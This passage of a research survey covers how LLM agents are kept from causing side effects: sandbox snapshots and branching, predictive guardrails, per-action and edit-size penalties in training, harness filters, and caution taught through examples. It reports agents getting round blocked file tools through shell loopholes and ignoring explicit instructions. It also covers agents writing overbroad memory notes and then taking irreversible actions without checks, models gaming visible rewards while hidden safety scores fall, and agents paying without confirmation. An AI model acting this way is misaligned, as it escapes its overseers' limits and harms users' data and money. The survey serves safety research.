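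*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) already provides the first step with a system for saving, restoring and branching an agent's environment. Taking a snapshot after every tool call and rolling back once at the end added 1% to the time for system-administration tasks and less than 3% for software build and configuration tasks.

Observing the consequences takes longer than copying the environment. If a job starts in eight hours, observing it takes eight hours unless the harness can move the clock forward in both branches. Restarting the program can reveal damage that appears at startup without the wait, but someone has to suspect that kind of damage first. Goals that take skill to achieve also require many attempts in each branch, which was the most resource-intensive part of measuring attainable values directly.

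The two branches will also differ for reasons unrelated to the command, since timestamps and process numbers vary from run to run. A third branch, in which the agent also waits, would help identify these differences, because anything that differs between the two waiting branches can't be an effect of the command.

Developers built these systems so that agents could search through alternative solutions, train on many copies of one situation, or recover from mistakes, and they report speed, memory use and task scores. With Planarian, for example, an agent that could return to earlier points in a Mario game scored 15 times as high as one that could not. The same snapshots would also work for an impact penalty, but a developer would still have to add a branch in which the agent waits and compare the outcomes.

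### Safety checks that run the action first

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a procedure close to this one. Before the agent acts, a program runs the proposed action in a separate sandbox and checks the result against safety policies. If the result breaks a policy, the agent must revise its action.

They tried this with Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows. Safety adherence, a score from 0 to 100 for staying within limits on tools, data and information flow, was 84.7 with the sandbox and 76.8 without any check. When a language model predicted the result instead, the score was 85.1, so real outcomes led to no better adherence than predicted ones. The sandbox also lowered the task-completion score from 83.6 to 78.3.

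This is partly because the sandbox verifies one action at a time, and violations still occurred later in the run. The test also has no branch in which the agent waits. It checks whether a result breaks a written policy, while an impact measure would calculate how much the result differs from that of inaction.

In a four-week audit of a company's marketing agent, Cong and colleagues used a sandbox to replay each action that their auditing model had flagged, without real effects. They then applied fixed rules to the event log to determine whether the action would have broken a policy. Only 8% of the agent's workflows had ended in a violation, but the score for unresolved risk, which counts only flags that the replay confirmed, was 0.61. Some of this risk had not yet caused harm, such as a campaign draft that contained restricted information and was still waiting to be sent.

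### Emails, payments and other people

Snapshots do not include the people who receive an agent's emails. Wang and Zheng say that discarding a branch in BranchFS does not reverse anything the agent did over the network. They suggest holding outgoing actions in a queue until the harness commits the branch.

A queue would keep the comparison from causing harm, but it would also hide the effects that the penalty is meant to measure. An email to the wrong customer would appear in the first branch as one message in the queue, with no reply, complaint or cancelled order, so it would look much the same as a harmless thank-you note.

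Planarian handles remote services by undoing changes, and its prototype does this for SQL databases. The agent's requests pass through a proxy, a program between the agent and the database. Before a change, the proxy saves the rows that the change will affect. It then makes the change and records which rows it touched, all as a single transaction. To go back, Planarian restores the local sandbox and undoes the database changes, starting with the most recent. If the proxy can't make a request reversible, it rejects the request without running it. On 50 database tasks, managing the sandbox and the database together added 3% to the total time.

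With an ordinary database, an undo function would let a harness try the options only one after the other. The harness would delete the rows, record the result, restore the rows, wait, and record the result again. It couldn't run the options in two branches that wrote to the same database, because each branch's changes would affect the other. Planarian therefore blocks a forked sandbox from using the proxy unless the database can create branches itself.

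Other people can notice the deletion before the harness reverses it. A customer who finds an order missing may place it again, and restoring the rows then leaves two orders. Planarian's guarantee of consistency assumes that nobody else can affect the data the agent reads or changes, which is not true of a shop's order table while customers are using it.

### When a restored state is safe to continue from

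Even if a harness restores every file and database row, earlier events can limit what the agent is allowed to do next. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, chooses a supplier and authorizes the payment. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay a second supplier.

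Zheng and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether such an operation is safe. It uses a record of past calls that the agent cannot alter, and it has three stages:

1. It lists every way the task can still finish without breaking the policy, given what the agent has already authorized.
2. It removes any way of proceeding that could leave a required result with no safe way to finish.
3. If nothing remains, it rejects the operation and gives a proof that no set of rules could make it safe. Otherwise, the remaining ways are exactly those the harness may allow.

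They prove that, for forks, restores and merges, this check never rejects a safe operation or accepts an unsafe one, provided that every tool call passes through the trusted software that keeps the record. They also prove that the record must show which calls refer to the same real-world action, even if it lists every call and authorization. Otherwise, the software can't tell whether a restored request to approve a purchase repeats the old approval or needs a new one.

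Another call may also go through while the algorithm is deciding whether an operation is safe. That call can make a safe operation unsafe, so the software has to check again before it proceeds.

When a harness runs branches to compute a stepwise penalty, discarding a branch doesn't cancel anything the agent authorized in it. If the agent makes a payment in a branch so that the harness can observe the result, the payment still goes through. The harness can compare branches freely only for calls whose effects stay inside the copy, and it has to estimate the effects of all others. Safety in this work also means complying with a stated policy and keeping required results possible. An authorized purchase can satisfy both conditions and still have a large impact.

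### Predicting the outcome with a language model

Ang and colleagues suggest that external services that don't offer versions of their data could be approximated by replaying recorded behavior or by using world models, which predict the state of the environment after an action. Language models can make these predictions in text. In ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, a language model simulated tools by writing the results they would have returned. This testing framework let developers test an agent on risky tasks without building the tools or putting anyone's data at risk.

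Newer systems make predictions while the agent is working. SafePred (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a language model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a set of safety policies. It then predicts the immediate change on the screen and, in general terms, the longer-term effect, including whether the action will create an obstacle and whether the agent could recover from it. If the model predicts a serious policy violation, the guardrail gives the agent an explanation and makes it choose again.

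In one case, an agent has to set up a Python project and considers changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. This would solve the immediate problem but break other software on the machine, and repairing that may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the current screen would probably allow the change.

SafePred avoids predicting the future step by step, because each prediction builds on the last and errors accumulate. If a model predicted each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. One broad statement about the long-term effect avoids this accumulation, but it is less useful for an impact measure, which requires an estimate of what would be different and by how much.

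On OS-Harm, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks with safety risks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the policies from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests web agents against hidden malicious instructions, SafePred raised policy compliance from 54.8% to 97.6%.

These results provide little evidence about predictions of delayed harm. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent without a guardrail already followed the policies 93.2% of the time, and SafePred raised this to 100%. If there were 44 tasks, which would fit these percentages, the improvement comes from three of them. With a general safety instruction in its prompt, the agent also followed the policies 100% of the time, but it completed almost none of the tasks. When guardrails labeled individual recorded actions on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred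 was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the best guardrail without predictions.

### How reliable the predictions are

Zhao and colleagues tested predictions separately from their effect on the agent. Seven models read recorded runs from HarnessAudit and from IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. For each proposed action, the models predicted whether that action or a specific later one would be risky. The predictions reached up to six actions ahead in HarnessAudit's digital workflows and up to three in the household tasks.

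Overall accuracy often stayed fairly stable as the models predicted further ahead, but for several models the share of risky cases detected fell sharply after the first action. Accuracy can stay stable despite this drop because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model detects only 10 of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is still 96%. A penalty based on its predictions would miss the other 40 risky actions.

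Some models with lower overall accuracy detected risks more consistently, so a designer who chose the most accurate model could get a worse safety check. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that text-based world models are more useful when they cover the relevant behavior and the environment is simple. A world model trained on recordings of ordinary use may have few examples of irreversible mistakes, because such mistakes are rare in ordinary use.

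Zhao and colleagues then let predictions block the agent's actions. The table shows three scores for four models, first without predictions and then with them. Safe success is the percentage of household runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

| Model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
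| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Blocking improved safety adherence for every model in the digital workflows, but it raised safe success in the household tasks for only one of the four. The agents also used more than six times as much text per task in the digital workflows and about three times as much in the household tasks.

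The improvement in the digital workflows doesn't show that the predictions were right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, safety adherence rose by another 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety adherence reached 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7, so the agent may have broken fewer rules because it did less.

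An impact penalty would depend more on the content of the predictions, because it subtracts one predicted outcome from another. Like the overseers, a language model that predicts the outcome of wiping the folder can't tell from the command whether a backup exists. A fork contains both the backup and the program, so the harness can find out by running the fork.

A harness could combine the two methods by running the command in a copy of the sandbox, holding any outgoing messages in a queue, and asking a language model only how the recipients would react. The model would then have to predict the effect of one email instead of the future of a whole machine. Its prediction of a customer's reply could be compared with the real reply only if the agent sends the email. In that case, its prediction of what the customer would have done without the email would remain untested.

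## Where a penalty can act: training, choice among actions, or instructions

An impact penalty can be applied during training or when the harness chooses among the commands a model proposes. A developer or user can also teach or tell the model to be careful, without computing a penalty. The original work applied the penalty in training, where the agent practiced until its policy did well on the task reward minus the penalty.

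### What training on a penalty assumes

Researchers trained and tested the grid-world agents in the same levels. The agents tried the harmful action, lost reward for it and gradually stopped choosing it. An agent that learns this way has to do the damage first, which is harmless in a game that resets after every episode.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, developers must never let an agent with real tools explore on a live system. The agent will try actions nobody anticipated, perhaps thousands of times. Training has to use a sandboxed copy or simulated services. The model therefore never practices on the user's folder, and whatever it learned about deleting files in sandboxes has to carry over to that folder.

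The original method also assumes that the penalty arrives at the step that caused it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how training methods divide a reward among an agent's actions. Runs often have 10 to more than 100 turns, and the reward is usually a single number at the end. Common methods apply that number equally to all the text the model wrote, so a mistaken third tool call receives the same reward as dozens of correct calls that follow it.

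GRPO trains a model by comparing the score of each attempt at a task with the average score of several attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to free disk space in the two-file folder. All eight succeed, but four also delete the configuration file. If only the task counts, every attempt earns 1 point, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing.

If the program subtracts 0.5 points for the lost file, the average falls to 0.75. The careful attempts then score 0.25 above the average and the careless ones 0.25 below, so training favors the careful attempts. But it also discourages every harmless command in the careless attempts, unless the program attaches the penalty to the deletion itself.

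### Side effects in end-of-task rewards

An end-of-task reward can reflect side effects if it depends on the whole final state. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes training for customer-service agents in which the reward for banking tasks depends on whether the final database matches the one a reference solution produces. An agent fails the task if the final database contains any extra change, but a failed attempt still earns a reward of up to 0.3, depending on how many of the reference actions the agent performed.

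This is closer to a ban than a penalty, since a trivial extra change fails the task just as a disastrous one does. Whether an agent passes also depends on what the database records. The tool for closing an account saves an optional reason, and the reference solutions give none, so an agent that gave a reason failed until the researchers changed the tool to save a default reason every time.

Other rewards use separate tests. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes LOOP, which trains agents on AppWorld and sets the reward to the fraction of tests passed. An unrequested change affects such a reward only if a test covers it, so training would neither encourage nor correct the duplicate payment request that Abrich found.

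Models don't reliably avoid side effects without an incentive. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the levels of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goals. In the box puzzle, the models' hidden scores were on average 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible rewards. The hidden score deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall, so the models must usually have left it in one of these places.

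Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward in other levels, where the hidden score measures different safety problems. Visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models quickly found a strategy that earned reward and settled on it before discovering the safer one.

### Penalties for single actions

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, attach the penalty to the action that causes it. Their method adds a second source of reward to the usual one for completing the task:

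1. For each action, a program applies fixed rules to the action and to the state before it.
2. If the action breaks a rule, for example because it is a destructive command, the program subtracts λ from the reward for that action's text only.
3. If the action is a required precaution, such as reading a record before changing it, the program adds β.
4. The program scales these rewards separately from the task reward, so that neither drowns out the other, and then combines them.

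Li and Shi tested this with Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Violations fell from 3.71 per task after ordinary training to 0.66 with the penalty. The model's productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per task, so it did not reduce violations by doing less. It solved 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference within the variation between training runs. Because both success rates are low, the experiment provides little evidence about models that usually succeed. On simpler tasks that Li and Shi wrote themselves, models of up to 8 billion parameters kept a high success rate with almost no violations.

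The rules also define what counts as a violation. A rule that matches the usual shell command for deleting a folder may not match a Python script that does the same thing, so the model could learn to cause the same damage in a way the rules don't cover. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand and left finding them automatically to future work.

When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run. The grid-world agents also stopped acting when the penalty's weight was too high, but GRPO can produce this result at a lower weight. On a hard task, all the early attempts may fail and receive the same task reward. Only the penalty then distinguishes them, so the attempt that did the least scores best. To counteract this, Li and Shi reward precautions and begin training with a few demonstrations of a compliant agent.

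### Penalties on the size of an edit

Coding agents often rewrite more of a program than a repair requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example in which changing one line would fix a bug. GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests.

They trained Qwen3-4B to make smaller repairs by inserting bugs into working programs, so that the smallest repair was known. The excess edit e is the share of the program that the model changed, minus the share that the smallest repair changes. A repair that passes the tests earns

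r = 0.1 − e

and a repair that fails earns −0.2. Because the formula subtracts the necessary change, the model loses nothing for the eggs in its omelette. The weight still matters, though. A working repair with an excess of more than 0.3 earns less than one that doesn't work.

The table compares training methods on kinds of bugs the model did not see in training. Two of the methods, supervised and preference training, learn from fixed examples instead of a reward.

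| Training | Repairs that pass the tests | Excess edit in passing repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Reward with the edit penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 |
| Imitating the smallest repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 |
| Preferring smaller repairs to larger ones | 78.7% | 0.092 |

The penalty cut excess edits by almost three quarters compared with a reward for correctness alone, and the model repaired slightly more programs. Its score on a general coding test stayed about the same. On real bugs in Java, a language not used in this training, it changed 35 tokens per repair instead of 52, but it fixed only 7% of the bugs with or without the training.

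Outside such experiments, nobody knows the smallest repair. *CROCODIL* (2026) uses the size of a human developer's edit instead, with the reward

1 / (1 + α · Dₘ / Dₕ)

where Dₘ and Dₕ measure the model's and the developer's edits by the characters and lines changed. With α = 1, an edit as large as the developer's earns 0.5, and one ten times as large earns 0.09. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes a penalty that needs no reference solution. It applies only to correct repairs, and only once enough of the model's attempts at a bug succeed, so that the model learns to fix the bug before it learns to fix it with few changes.

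These penalties resemble the state-difference penalty in SafeLife because they measure how much changed, not what the change led to. Changing one digit in a configuration file is a tiny edit, but it may stop the program from starting. Reformatting the whole file is a large edit that may have no effect.

### Learned judges as a source of penalties

A language model could judge harm that no rule or edit distance captures. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge reads the agent's whole run, including its tool calls, so it can lower the run's reward because of an unsafe step even if the final answer looks acceptable. But the judge gives the whole run one number, which doesn't identify the unsafe step.

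Separate scores for each step would do so, but they can disrupt training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which a process reward model scored the steps. The trained model stopped marking its final answers in the required way, and its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points to 4%. Adding a reward for correct answers did not prevent the collapse. Li and Shi avoid learned judges because a model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing what the judge is meant to measure.

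None of these training methods computes reachability or attainable values. A developer could compute them most easily during training, though, because a program can fork the sandbox at any step and emails sent from it don't reach real people. The developer could also run the many attempts that AUP requires once, ahead of time, instead of making users wait for them before each command.

### Choosing among proposed actions

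A harness can apply a penalty without retraining the model, which helps when the model belongs to another company. It can block a command, as POLAR does, or rank several candidates, as Overman and Bayati do. Either way, the model's tendencies stay the same, and the harness can choose only from what the model proposes.

Suppose the model proposes the careful command, deleting only the log, in one of ten attempts. If the harness samples five proposals independently, the chance that at least one is careful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Otherwise, even with a perfect penalty, the harness can only choose the least harmful of five bad commands or stop the task. Training could instead make the model usually propose the careful command.

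A blocked model may also reach the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file damage and found that 77 involved a shell loophole. For instance, when a harness blocks its file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent can still print the file with a shell command, because the tool's restrictions don't apply to the shell.

Five of the six popular harnesses that Zhong and colleagues examined tried to close this loophole with built-in filters that look for forbidden text in commands. Each filter had between 10 and about 150 rules. These filters failed in 52 reports. There are many ways to delete a file, and a harmless-looking command to build a program can run a hidden script that changes other files. An impact penalty would avoid this weakness if it compared the files themselves, but not if it judged only the command's wording.

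Sandboxes restrict effects directly, but 41 reports described sandboxes that didn't fit the task. Some blocked legitimate work, so users turned them off. Others left the agent free to delete any file inside the sandbox.

### Telling the model to be careful

An instruction needs no state description, baseline or training, yet it can work well. When Zhu and colleagues used prompts to ask leading models to keep as much of the original code as possible, excess edits fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The average fell from 0.195 to 0.131, leaving two thirds of the excess, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

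Instructions can also fail completely. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of them, the agent ignored the instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context while shortening a long session. Some reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context. These reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often instructions work.

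A later instruction can also cancel the model's usual caution. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write notes to themselves and read them in later sessions. Each agent first started a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note.

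In a new session, the agent read the note and faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment. In each, asking the user or running an available check would have revealed a problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often the agent took the irreversible action without doing either.

| Model | Without notes | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
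| Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 35–58% |

The ranges cover coding and everyday tasks, including both tasks where the agent should have asked and tasks where it could have checked for itself. The notes came only from coding tasks, but they increased unsafe actions about as much in everyday tasks as in coding tasks. They also led agents to skip checks that would not have bothered the user.

Part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. Of 599 notes, 93% were rated broader than what the user had said. In one, the agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm deletions and that future sessions should just proceed. But agents still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when they read the original conversation instead of a note, so better notes would reduce the problem without removing it.

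Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The comparison is still informative because the same models were almost always careful on the same tasks without the notes.

### Teaching caution with EffectWorld

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to make caution a lasting habit in small models. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. Each tool has a declaration that classifies its effect:

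- A pure tool only computes something from its inputs.
- A read tool looks at data without changing it.
- A write tool makes a change that the agent can correct later.
- A destructive tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

The declaration also states whether repeating a call is harmless and which records the tool reads and writes. The agent must therefore get the user's confirmation before a destructive call, must not repeat a write that would create a duplicate, and must read a record before changing it.

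A program called the replay verifier reruns the agent's recorded calls from a fresh copy of the starting state. The agent succeeds if it reached the goal, gave the user the required facts, changed nothing outside the goal and followed all three rules. The verifier needs no human labels and no language model as a judge.

Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on almost 6,000 correct runs from the office, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They tested the model on familiar kinds of office tasks, on harder ones with new kinds of request, and in an online shop whose tools were new to it.

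| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | Success | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Harder office tasks | Success | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Unseen shop | Success | 74.4% | 82.6% |
| Unseen shop | Destructive calls without confirmation | 7 | 24 |

In the familiar office, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, and an early fine-tuned version made none. In the shop, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The original model usually asked before spending money, but the fine-tuned versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. The overall success rate doesn't reveal this problem because it rose with the model's improvement at other shop tasks.

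Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. By default, the model receives a tool's name, description and inputs, but not its declared effect. They therefore trained another version with the effects written into the descriptions and with varied tool names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19.

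Training on pairs of good and bad actions had a larger effect. One version made only 5 such calls, but its success rate in the shop was 17 points lower than that of a comparable model trained without the pairs.

The training method may be part of the reason. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to imitate the smallest repairs fixed 93% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 46% of those with unfamiliar kinds. The model trained with a reward fixed 80% of the first group and 78% of the second. The replay verifier could supply such a reward, but Kovalenko and Redchych trained only on prepared examples. New tools may also be a harder test than new kinds of bug.

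### A learned habit or a computed penalty

The case for a learned habit is strongest where nobody can list the states or define inaction. Without notes, the two Claude models checked first in more than 99% of the high-stakes cases, which ranged from education to security, even though no program had computed what was at stake. GPT-6 Astra likewise took almost no destructive actions in OpenAI's tests with confusing instructions. A habit also influences which commands the model proposes, which a filter can't do.

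But an operator can't read a habit the way they can read a rule or a penalty. In the shop experiment, only a test with new tools revealed that the habit depended on tool names. A penalty that a harness computes from the files doesn't depend on the tool's name or on what the agent's notes contain. It doesn't have to generalize from examples either, although it misses everything outside its record of the state.

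Only a penalty that the harness computes while the agent works has these advantages. If a developer uses the penalty only in training, the agent is left with another learned habit, with the same uncertainty about whether it will carry over to new tools.

A cautious model can also cause damage when it doesn't realize that a command is dangerous. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands "~" to that directory's path. A model that asks before dangerous deletions might not ask before deleting what it takes to be one small file. A program that compared the files before and after the command would detect the loss at once.

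Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that combines such a record with the model's judgment. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, shows the agent which files each command changed, and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with ordinary harnesses, and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, they noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, they kept the changes because they took them to be part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes before they reached the real files.
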